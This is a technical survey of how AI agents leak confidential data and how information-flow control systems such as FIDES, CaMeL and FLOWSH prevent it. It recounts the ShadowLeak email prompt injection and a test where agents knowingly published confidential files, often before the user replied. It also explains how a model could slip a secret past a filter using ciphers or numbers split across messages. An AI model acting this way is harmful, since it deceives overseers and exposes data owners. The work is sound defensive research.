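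The largest gap is missing labels. Bertram notes that a label rule has nothing to match in a library of unlabelled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, due in January 2027, that would keep unlabelled items out of answers from a related product, Copilot Cowork, if Purview has already classified their contents as sensitive. The control's effectiveness would depend on how well the classification methods work.

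Copilot can also pass labels on to what it produces. It has done this in Word since early 2024, and Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that Microsoft extended this in July 2026 to files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates, which now receive the highest label found in the data they drew on. In Kusenberg's test, Copilot turned a conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report and labeled it "Highly Confidential" although nobody had asked for a label. Because the label depends on where the data came from, this method would work equally well on a full paraphrase. It covers chat less well than files, because the label beside a chat reply is only a notice to the user and isn't attached to the text if the user pastes it into an email.

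### The Copilot failure of early 2026

A software bug can stop DLP from working even when the rules and labels are correct. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, despite DLP policies that should have excluded them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft began distributing a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

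Accounts of the harm differ. The AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), refers to privacy breaches. In a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said its access controls had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails. Copilot works with the permissions of the person who asks, so the fault alone would not have shown anyone an email they could not already open. On that account, confidential text entered the context of an assistant that should never have received it, which is exposure but not yet a leak.

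The failure still shows the risk of relying on one layer of protection. The organisations had configured everything properly and could discover the fault only by noticing confidential material in Copilot's answers.

### ShadowLeak and the location of the check

DLP software can inspect only the traffic that passes through the places where it is installed. On an employee's laptop or the office network, it can inspect data that the employee sends, but not data that an agent sends from its provider's computers.

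The security company Radware demonstrated this in 2025 with a weakness it called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search the web and, if the user connects them, private sources such as a Gmail inbox. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes how a single email containing planted instructions could make the agent send personal details from the inbox to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a routine summary of the inbox, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

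The agent made the outgoing web request from OpenAI's servers, so the request left no trace on the customer's network and a DLP tool there would have had no traffic to inspect. Radware's researchers called such threats "nearly impossible to detect" from the customer's side. They added that safeguards focused on the agent's visible output miss actions it takes through its tools, so someone reading the final summary would have seen nothing wrong.

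Radware reported the weakness to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and Radware knew of no real attack that used it. Even after the fix, only the provider can inspect requests that leave its servers. The customer can decide which private sources to connect, and can ask the provider for records of what the agent did.

Location also explains part of the screenshot leak that Glow uncovered, because most of the images were in employees' personal accounts, which their employers' scanners couldn't reach. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 56% of security leaders said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. Only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. BlackFog sells protection against data theft,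 and its survey measured what managers believe, not what a detector would catch.

### The Cyberhaven test

In November 2026 Cyberhaven published an experiment in which AI agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. The company had an interest in the result because on 5 November it had announced a product for securing the data that agents handle (Cyberhaven, 2026).

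In Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), five models each acted as an agent in the same simulated marketing department, with instructions to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could use internal documents that included customer data and board papers marked confidential. Three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs. The other two did so in 30 of their 40 runs.

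The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway. Asking for permission did not help much, partly because the researchers had set up the simulated user to tell the agent to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user replied.

Cyberhaven did not include its own agent security product in the experiment, so the 87% measures how often agents disclosed confidential information, not how often DLP or any other detector failed. The figure comes from one simulated company and one task that required the agent to publish something. An automated judge classified the runs. Human reviewers checked 29 of them, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29, and agreed with the judge's detailed classification in 26.

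The agent published a complete confidential file in only 16 of the 57 disclosures by the open-weight models. In the other 41, it put information from the files into something new. A DLP rule that recognises confidential files would have missed these, and a fingerprint would have caught only those that kept enough of the original wording.

A strict rule against sending out anything from an internal source would have stopped the leaks, but it might also have stopped the task, because the agent needed internal sales figures to write the public report. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem. It simulates office tasks in which information flows in five directions, and tests whether an agent can pass on what the recipient needs while withholding what is sensitive.

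### Limits of filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a filter would have limits in principle even if it understood messages as well as a careful human reader does. Their three-part argument is about filters that stop models from giving out dangerous information, but it applies equally to secrets.

First, a model can write programs as well as prose. To determine whether a program would print the secret, a filter would have to predict what the program does when run. No algorithm can do that for every program, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

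Second, a model that follows instructions can transform its output in any way that the recipient knows how to reverse, so the filter can inspect only the transformed text. With a suitable cipher, the same text could decrypt to a secret under one key and to something harmless under another. No filter, however capable, could determine from the text alone which message was sent.

Third, a recipient can assemble forbidden information from pieces that are each permissible. Suppose the secret code is 482915. An assistant picks the number 731204 at random and puts it in one message as a reference number, then puts 751711 in another. Whatever the code is, each number alone is equally likely to be any of the million possibilities, so it contains no information about the code. But the two numbers add up to 1,482,915, and the last six digits are the code. A filter that checked each message separately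 would correctly find that neither revealed anything.

These results rule out a perfect filter, but they don't show that filters are useless. An overseer who expects a short project summary can block programs and encrypted text with little disruption, because an honest assistant has no reason to send them. The third part is harder to overcome. A filter that remembers earlier messages could add the two reference numbers together, but it would have to find the right combination among countless possible ones.

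DLP's defenders can accept all of this because they built the tools mainly to catch accidents and careless copying. An employee who pastes a customer list into an email to the wrong person does not encrypt it first. Microsoft's example for its prompt controls is a company whose staff might type customers' addresses or debit card numbers into Copilot. Patterns, exact matching and fingerprints suit that kind of mistake, so they are worth using even though a determined spy could avoid them.

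That defence assumes that a careless leak will look like a copy. This is reasonable for people, who find it easier to paste a paragraph than to rewrite it, but language models routinely rewrite text, and they have to when asked for a summary or a report. An agent can therefore produce a paraphrase that scores zero against a fingerprint, as the Leeds example did, without trying to hide anything. An overseer who matches only words will find this mistake as hard to catch as deliberate disguise. Partly for this reason, Cyberhaven advises customers to consider where data came from as well as what it looks like, and regards an agent's first call to an unfamiliar outside service as a stronger warning than any single content match.

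## Labels that follow the data through an agent

A label protects reworded text only if it stays attached to the new version. Taint tracking keeps labels attached inside an agent by copying the labels of all inputs onto whatever the agent computes from them. The labels record who may read the data and whether to trust it, and information-flow control checks them before each action.

### Lattices and joins

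Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice in 1976, and the designers of AI agents still use that structure. A lattice is a set of labels with an order among them, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, with public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file but not the reverse.

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Since public ⊔ secret = secret, a report that draws on one public and one secret document is secret. In general, if a program computes z from x and y, then

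label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

Labels for integrity, meaning how far to trust the data, work the same way. Here trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data can safely go wherever untrusted data is allowed, but not the reverse. The join of the two is untrusted, so a summary that draws on even one email from a stranger is untrusted. A system can track both properties by giving each item a pair of labels and joining each part separately.

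Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for an office, where most documents are open to some people and closed to others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a "readers" lattice, in which the label is the set of people who may read the data. Only someone who may read both sources should read a text that combines them, so joining two labels means intersecting two sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then

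{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A smaller set is a more restrictive label. Joining can remove readers but never add any.

### A reply that would tell Marco too much

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One from Priya contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. An agent with both emails in its context might put the figures in its reply to Marco.

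Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. Anything the agent writes after reading both therefore has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the first label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The join would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out.

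The rule is so broad that it also blocks a reply to Marco that says only "Thanks, I'll get back to you", and any reply to Priya, who isn't allowed to read Marco's email. An agent that handled each email in a fresh context would avoid both problems.

### How FIDES tracks labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. Its simplest version works like this:

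1. The user's request and the standing instructions start as trusted and public. Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. For an email, the permitted readers can be the sender and the recipients.
2. The software adds the tool's result to the context and joins the result's label to the label of the context.
3. The model writes its next output, and the software gives that output the join of everything in the context, since it cannot tell which parts mattered.
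4. If the output is a tool call, a policy check compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the rules for that tool. No language model takes part in this decision.
5. If the call passes, the software runs the tool. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read, and the loop returns to step 2.

The labels in Alex's inbox develop as follows, if the agent treats all email as untrusted:

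| New item | Its label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Priya's email | Untrusted, {Alex, Priya} | Untrusted, {Alex, Priya} |
| Marco's email | Untrusted, {Alex, Marco} | Untrusted, {Alex} |
| Draft reply to Marco | Untrusted, {Alex} | Untrusted, {Alex} |

The check in step 4 can enforce two basic policies. The integrity policy lets the agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. The draft reply to Marco violates both policies.

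Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection. Planted instructions could still make the agent send a message, though only to people allowed to read its contents. The integrity policy alone keeps outsiders from steering the agent, but an agent that has read only trusted data can still send a secret to the wrong person by mistake.

Microsoft has added experimental versions of this design to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, and to its own Agent Framework. The Copilot version treats content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds cannot post to a public place. This blocks a known attack where a stranger uses a bug report to request private code. The prototype does not yet cover all of the agent's tools.

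### Declassification

Organisations often need to release confidential information, for example when a company publishes its results. Joining labels never adds a permitted reader, so such a release requires declassification, which is a deliberate, authorised lowering of a confidentiality label. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, in which someone with authority marks untrusted data as trusted.

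Robust declassification prevents attackers from triggering a release. It allows a release only when the decision to make it came from a trusted context. Suppose Alex writes "Send Marco the sales figures", and the agent gets the figures from a trusted company database. Nothing an outsider wrote could have affected the decision, so the system can treat the release as intentional. If the agent had read a stranger's email first, the system would block the release, because the email might have prompted it.

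Microsoft gives a sample policy of this kind for posting messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. If the context is trusted, the agent may post. If not, the policy looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them have permission to read the content. Otherwise, the user sees a list of the people who would gain access and decides whether to post the message.

The weak point is the assumption that a model in a trusted context does what the user intended. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that its design trusts the user, the main model and the tools. A model that is careless or works against its overseers breaks the assumption. If everything that Glow's coding agents had read counted as trusted, robust declassification would have allowed the upload of their private screenshots. Without this exception,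 the confidentiality policy would have blocked the upload, provided the screenshots had labels and the check covered the upload.

### Hiding data from the main model

In the simple version of FIDES, one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards. The full version keeps such data out of the context. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

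Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to go to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. The main model calls the email tool. The software stores the emails and returns the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise `#read_emails_0`. This second model is isolated: it can read the emails but cannot call tools. The software stores its summary in another variable, `#query_llm_0`, with the emails' labels.
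3. The main model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and `#query_llm_0`. The software fills in the summary, checks the labels and sends the message.

The main model never read the emails, so its decision to send a message and its choice of recipient are still trusted. The summary is untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message while requiring a trusted recipient. Instructions planted in an email could still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model return an empty summary, but they could not change who receives it. Willison proposed this split between two models in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

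Storing data in a variable doesn't remove its restrictions. The summary has the same label as the emails, so if the colleague isn't allowed to read the emails, the confidentiality policy blocks the summary.

Some tasks depend on what a variable contains. For example, an agent that must create a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request has to check for one. FIDES lets the main model open a variable, which adds the variable's label to the context and restricts later actions. The main model can also query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit, and a policy may allow that.

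### CaMeL fixes the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is stricter. The main model sees the user's request, writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python and never reads the data the program handles. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a program that reads the messages in a chat channel, uses an isolated model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Instructions planted in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the main model finished writing it before any messages were read. They could still make the isolated model return a different address. To handle that case, CaMeL gives each tool a policy, a small function that checks the origin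 and permitted readers of every argument before the call. The policy can block a message to an address taken from untrusted text.

A CaMeL program can contain branches that depend on what it finds, but the main model has to write them all in advance. Unlike CaMeL's main model, an agent built on FIDES can read a to-do list and then decide what to do, but doing so restricts its context.

CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is sound, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps. First, CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program actually assigns to that variable. If a secret decides whether the program skips an assignment, the variable can reveal the secret while still labelled "public", as in Denning and Denning's two-line program. Second, the software that retries failed programs sits outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt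 can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can add up to a large leak.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. The benchmark plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

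Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner, which puts every tool result into the context. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES with policy checks off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner, so the main benefit of the variables was that more tasks could finish under those policies.

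With GPT-4o and the four settings weighted equally, enforcement halved the basic planner's task completion rate, from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% of tasks with enforcement, and the paper reports this gap of 8 percentage points as "8% more tasks". With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the gap grew to 16 points. FIDES did worse than the basic planner in travel booking (41% against 73%), where the policies allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

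The perfect security score depends on labels and policies that suit the attacks. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company would not know in advance which fields attacks would use. *APPA* (2026) tested two FIDES configurations on another benchmark, AgentThreatBench. In one test condition, between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the configuration and model. These results apply to the policies used in that test, and stricter ones might have done better.

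Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". Garby and colleagues reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5 when its policies were off, but only 37.5% with each model when they were on.

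In the same reruns, much of the protection came from fixing the program first. With the policies off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. With the policies on, none of 588 attacks succeeded. Enforcing the policies stopped the few remaining attacks in this test but almost halved the number of completed tasks.

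Several designs from 2026 try to reduce that drawback. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, which lets the main model endorse particular pieces of untrusted data while it writes the program, before it has seen any of them. Using GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs with enforcement on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if the user has told the agent to follow whatever the file says. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but also could not do some legitimate tasks.

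Kolluri and colleagues tell the main model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Their planner, PRUDENTIA, can also ask the user to endorse a document once, such as a ten-item to-do list, instead of requesting approval for each of ten actions. With GPT-5, it completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 43.4% for a basic planner with the same checks. When approvals were available, PRUDENTIA needed about 7 across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 41. With the older GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%), so knowing the labels and policies seems to help only a model that is good enough at planning.

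*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) takes the stricter approach. As in CaMeL, the model writes a complete plan before it sees any data, and a checker then follows the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. If a confidential value determines which branch the plan takes, every step in that branch inherits the value's label. Results saved for a later request keep their labels too. Enforcement reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero in 949 attack runs, but it reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about half of all plans, usually because they used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data.

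| System | Model | Tasks | Completed without enforcement | Completed with enforcement | Successful attacks with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | GPT-4o | All four settings | 84% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | All four settings | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | Banking | Not reported | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano | All four settings | 53% | 29% | 0 of 949 |

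The models, tasks and ways of averaging differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair. AgentDojo tests only prompt injection, and some of its attacks aim at an unwanted action, such as a payment, rather than a data leak. The zeros therefore do not measure how often labels would catch an accidental leak.

### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy concerns any two states of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that have the same public data but may have different secrets. If g is the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes when it starts from d₁, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public data.

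The comparison applies the same calls to both states. Noninterference would let the agent start again from d₂, where a different secret might lead it to make different calls. Explicit secrecy therefore covers data that moves directly into an output, but not what an outsider learns from seeing which tools the agent called or in what order, such as a positive test result revealed by an appointment with a specialist. The formal model also excludes the timing of actions and the length of network packets. The proof treats the language model as deterministic, but most language models are not deterministic in practice.

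Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would more or less forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Schneider's monitor imposes nearly the same restriction, since it blocks all sending once a program has read a file.

Garby and colleagues prove a version of noninterference for every program in a small language they designed for agents, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof, which a computer has checked, covers the choice of action and allows for randomness, but a program can still leak information by whether it finishes. The guarantee for secrets still holds if the main model endorses untrusted data.

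Both kinds of proof assume that the labels are correct. In FIDES, trusted code around each tool supplies the labels, and no later check catches an error there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so a policy written for the old version would keep approving calls to it.

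### The three summaries again

In the example of the six-digit code, the label on the file with the code does not include the outside partner. Once the file is in the context, the label on everything the assistant writes excludes the partner too, and the confidentiality policy gives the same answer for all three summaries:

| Summary | Does it reveal anything about the code? | Result of the check |
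|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | No | Blocked |
| Digits written as number words | The whole code | Blocked |
| "On track" or "on schedule", depending on the code | One bit | Blocked |

The check catches even the implicit flow in the third summary because the software labels the whole text as if every word depended on the code, regardless of how the model used its context. For the same reason, the check also blocks the harmless summary.

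If the file came from a trusted source and the assistant had read nothing untrusted, robust declassification would instead allow all three summaries, on the assumption that the user meant to release whatever the summaries contained.

Variables can help when the code is separate from the rest of the project data. If the software stores the code in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, the assistant can write the plain summary in an unrestricted context and send it. By design, it cannot write the other two, because the model hasn't seen the code. FIDES would need a small change to work this way, since in the AgentDojo tests it hid data only when the data was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential.

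The separation fails when the code appears in the same paragraph as the project news. The isolated model then has to read both, its summary inherits the code's label, and the check blocks the message again. Such restrictions build up over a long task, a problem known as label creep. A system can relax them safely only if it can find out which inputs influenced the text.

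## Provenance records of files, programs and connections

FIDES and CaMeL track data as it passes through an agent's own tools. Many agents can also run commands on a computer, and a single command may start several programs that read files, write new ones and contact servers. The data these programs handle may never enter the model's context. To follow it, an overseer needs information from the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and the network.

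The operating system can supply labels or a provenance record. A label is a restriction that applies now. The label {Alex, Priya} on a file shows a monitor who may read it, but not how the file came to have that label. A provenance record is a stored history of the data, programs and connections that contributed to the file, and an investigator can search it months later. Suppose a company discovers in June that a file it has shared freely since March contains customers' passwords. A new label would restrict the file only from June onwards, but a provenance record could show what other files had been made from it since March and where they went.

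Content credentials and watermarks are also called provenance tools. Content credentials are signed statements, attached to a file, about who or what made it and how they edited it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks a text or image as the work of a particular AI system. But neither would show whether the six-digit code had influenced a project summary, since the same assistant wrote all three summaries.

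### A graph of processes, files and connections

A provenance record is usually a graph whose nodes are processes (running programs), files, network connections and users. Each edge points from a result back to something that contributed to it, for example from a file to the process that wrote it, or from a process to a file it read.

Suppose the six-digit code is in a file called `code.txt`. A script reads that file and writes `notes.txt`, a second program compresses the notes into `notes.gz`, and a third uploads the compressed file to a partner's server. The graph leads from the connection back to the code:

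```
connection to partner
  → upload program → notes.gz
  → compression program → notes.txt
  → script → code.txt
```

To check the connection, a monitor collects every node that the connection's edges point to, then every node that those point to, and so on until it finds nothing new. If `code.txt` is among these ancestors, the connection may have carried the code. The monitor doesn't read the files' contents, so the check works even though compression made the code unrecognizable.

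Each write to a file creates a new node with a higher version number, so the monitor can tell whether a program read `notes.txt` before or after the script wrote the code to it.

*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) presented Linux Provenance Modules, which record such a graph inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux already has checkpoints at which the kernel decides whether to allow an operation that affects security. The researchers added more than 170 recording steps, one after each checkpoint. Earlier work had verified that a checkpoint comes before every such operation, so they argue that the record has no gaps. The system blocks any operation it fails to record.

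Recording added 2.7% to the roughly ten minutes needed to compile the Linux kernel. It also produced 3.7 gigabytes of raw records, which became a graph of 6.5 million nodes. Searching the graph was fast, taking only 21 milliseconds even for an item with 17,696 ancestors. But the graph keeps growing for as long as the computer runs, and the researchers expected older systems to have far larger graphs.

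*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, a 2017 paper on a later recorder called CamFlow, explains why the earlier systems had not come into wide use. Some slowed computers down too much or generated too much data. Others worked only on long-outdated kernels or on a single system.

### Blocking a file because of its ancestors

Bates and colleagues used their records to build what they believed was the first data loss prevention system to rely on provenance. Their program sends files out of a company's network. Each rule names a destination and a set of sensitive sources. Before sending a file to that destination, the program finds the file's ancestors and blocks the transfer if they include every source in the rule.

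The rules use sets because data can become more sensitive when combined. A company might let staff share a list of surnames or a list of birth dates, but not a file containing both.

The researchers compared this check with Spider, an open-source scanner that looks for patterns. Spider recognised a file they had created of valid US Social Security numbers, but missed it when they compressed it. The provenance check identified both versions as sensitive. It could also distinguish real numbers from a developer's invented test data, because the test data has different ancestors. This demonstration used only one file, so it doesn't show how often either method fails.

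Provenance checks can also restrict too much. Bates and colleagues give the example of an image converter that reads `a.png` and `b.png` and writes `a.jpg` and `b.jpg`. The kernel can detect only that one process read two files and wrote two, so it has to treat each new image as dependent on both originals. The researchers changed the converter to report which original each new image came from, and accepted the report only after checking that nobody had tampered with the program.

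Agents make this problem worse. If an agent reads 100 files and writes one email, the operating system's record makes all 100 files ancestors of the email.

### TaintDroid and commercial data lineage

An operating system's record doesn't show how data moves inside a program, but some systems can track this. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) did so on Android phones by tagging private data and following the tags as apps ran. Tracking slowed a test of pure computation by 14%. Of 30 popular apps, 20 potentially misused private information, and *TaintDroid* (2014), the journal version, reports a similar share in a second study from 2012. These were ordinary apps that people had chosen to install, and the researchers did not need to know in advance what a leak would look like.

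Companies that sell DLP now offer "data lineage", a history of where a sensitive file came from and where it went. According to Netskope's documentation, its product takes events that the company's other tools already collected and matches them by file identifier, file metadata, user and time. An investigator looking into a DLP alert can use the resulting graph to trace a file through renames, edits and transfers. Trend Micro offers a similar graph of how sensitive data moved between computers, but customers must first specify which network locations to monitor. Getvisibility records events such as creating, copying, sharing and uploading a file, and marks external sharing in red as high risk.

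These products mainly help people investigate a leak after it happens. They also infer connections from separate events, whereas Linux Provenance Modules record each operation as the kernel carries it out. The difference matters when an agent reads a confidential file and writes a summary in a new one. A product that follows files through copies, renames and edits could easily treat the summary as a new file with no history, because none of those events links it to the original.

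### How FLOWSH monitors an agent's commands

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell, a program that runs typed commands, with added controls for AI agents. It combines operating-system monitoring with the labels that FIDES uses. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and some also worked on FIDES.

Label systems such as FIDES check a tool call before it runs, which works for a tool that does one predictable thing, such as sending an email. Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, because it may download a script and run it. FLOWSH therefore lets the command run and checks its effects before they reach the rest of the computer or the internet. It has five main parts:

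- A sandbox, which is a closed environment for running programs. Each command runs in a new one and can reach the outside only through files and network connections that FLOWSH monitors.
- A file monitor inside the kernel, which notes every file that the command or any program it starts opens for reading. It counts the whole file as read even if the program looks at only one line or none.
- A network proxy, a program through which all traffic must pass. It identifies the server at the other end and checks each request before forwarding it. A request to read a web page counts as sending data.
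- Labels stored with the files. They remain when the agent starts a new conversation or the computer restarts, and commands in the sandbox cannot alter them.
- A holding area for changes. The command can see and use the files it has written, but no other program can until FLOWSH has checked them.

FLOWSH keeps one label for each command by joining the labels of the agent's context, every file the command opens and every server it contacts. The command's output and any files it writes receive the final label. If the file monitor fails to record something, FLOWSH applies the most restrictive label, because the command may have read any file.

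FLOWSH uses the same kind of observations as a provenance record but stores only the resulting label. The label marks `notes.txt` as confidential for later commands but doesn't show which source made it so.

### One command that reads a file and contacts a server

Suppose an agent is comparing published research with a private project. Only the user and the research group may read the file `design.md`. The agent has just read a paper from the web, so its context is untrusted and public. It then runs a command that reads `design.md`, writes notes and sends them to an outside server.

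1. FLOWSH starts the command in a sandbox. The command's label begins as the label of the agent's context: untrusted, and anyone may read.
2. The command opens `design.md`, and the file monitor records this.
3. The command writes `notes.txt`, which goes into the holding area.
4. The command tries to contact the server. FLOWSH pauses it, processes any outstanding file records and updates the label to untrusted, {user, research group}.
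5. The proxy checks the policy, which allows the request if the label is trusted or if the server is among the permitted readers. Neither is true, so the proxy returns an error and sends nothing.
6. The command finishes. The policy allows untrusted data in ordinary project files, so FLOWSH saves `notes.txt` with the command's label.
7. FLOWSH tells the agent which server it blocked. The agent can ask the user to approve the transfer, and if the user agrees, FLOWSH permits it for one further command.

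FLOWSH handles files and network requests differently because it can discard a file but cannot take back a request once it is sent. If a command changes several files and the policy forbids one of the changes, the user must accept or reject all the changes, since keeping only some could leave the files inconsistent.

Like FIDES, FLOWSH would also have blocked a harmless sentence that owed nothing to `design.md`.

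### Tests of FLOWSH

The researchers tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, and 17 knowledge-work tasks they wrote, such as sorting software bug reports or planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. They ran each task three times.

Three ordinary sandboxes and a simpler form of information-flow control were tested for comparison. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one protects certain system files and limits network access to commonly used sites, and the strict one blocks all changes to files and nearly all network access. The simpler form of information-flow control labels the output of every command as untrusted and confidential.

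In one set of runs, each system asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. For the lax sandbox, that meant every command. In another set, nobody was available to approve anything, so FLOWSH and the simple label system blocked those actions, while the sandboxes allowed whatever their fixed rules permitted. The results for the knowledge-work tasks were as follows:

| System | Tasks completed with approvals | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
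|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple label system | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

With approvals available, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task than the lax sandbox and completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it made 22.5 times fewer requests (0.4 per completed task instead of 9.7) and completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. Some of that loss occurred because FLOWSH has no feature for keeping a program running after its command ends. Of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, 21 needed a program that kept running, such as a server.

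The attacks came from 19 test cases with instructions planted in emails, web pages and similar material. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text. No attack succeeded against FLOWSH in either set of runs. The runs without approvals are more informative, because in the runs with approvals the simulated approver rejected every attack by design, and even the lax sandbox had a perfect score.

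Only eight of the 19 cases were attempts to steal data, while the other 11 were attempts to overwrite protected files. The researchers also wrote the attacks, the labels and the policy, so the zero is weak evidence of how FLOWSH would perform with labels set up by a busy company. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) made a similar assumption about the model and sent harmful tool calls directly to the checks around it. Those checks, which include sensitivity labels, blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but the attacks covered many kinds of harm besides leaks.

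Without human approval, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs of tasks that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Tasks with both kinds of data give an agent the lethal trifecta if it can also send data.

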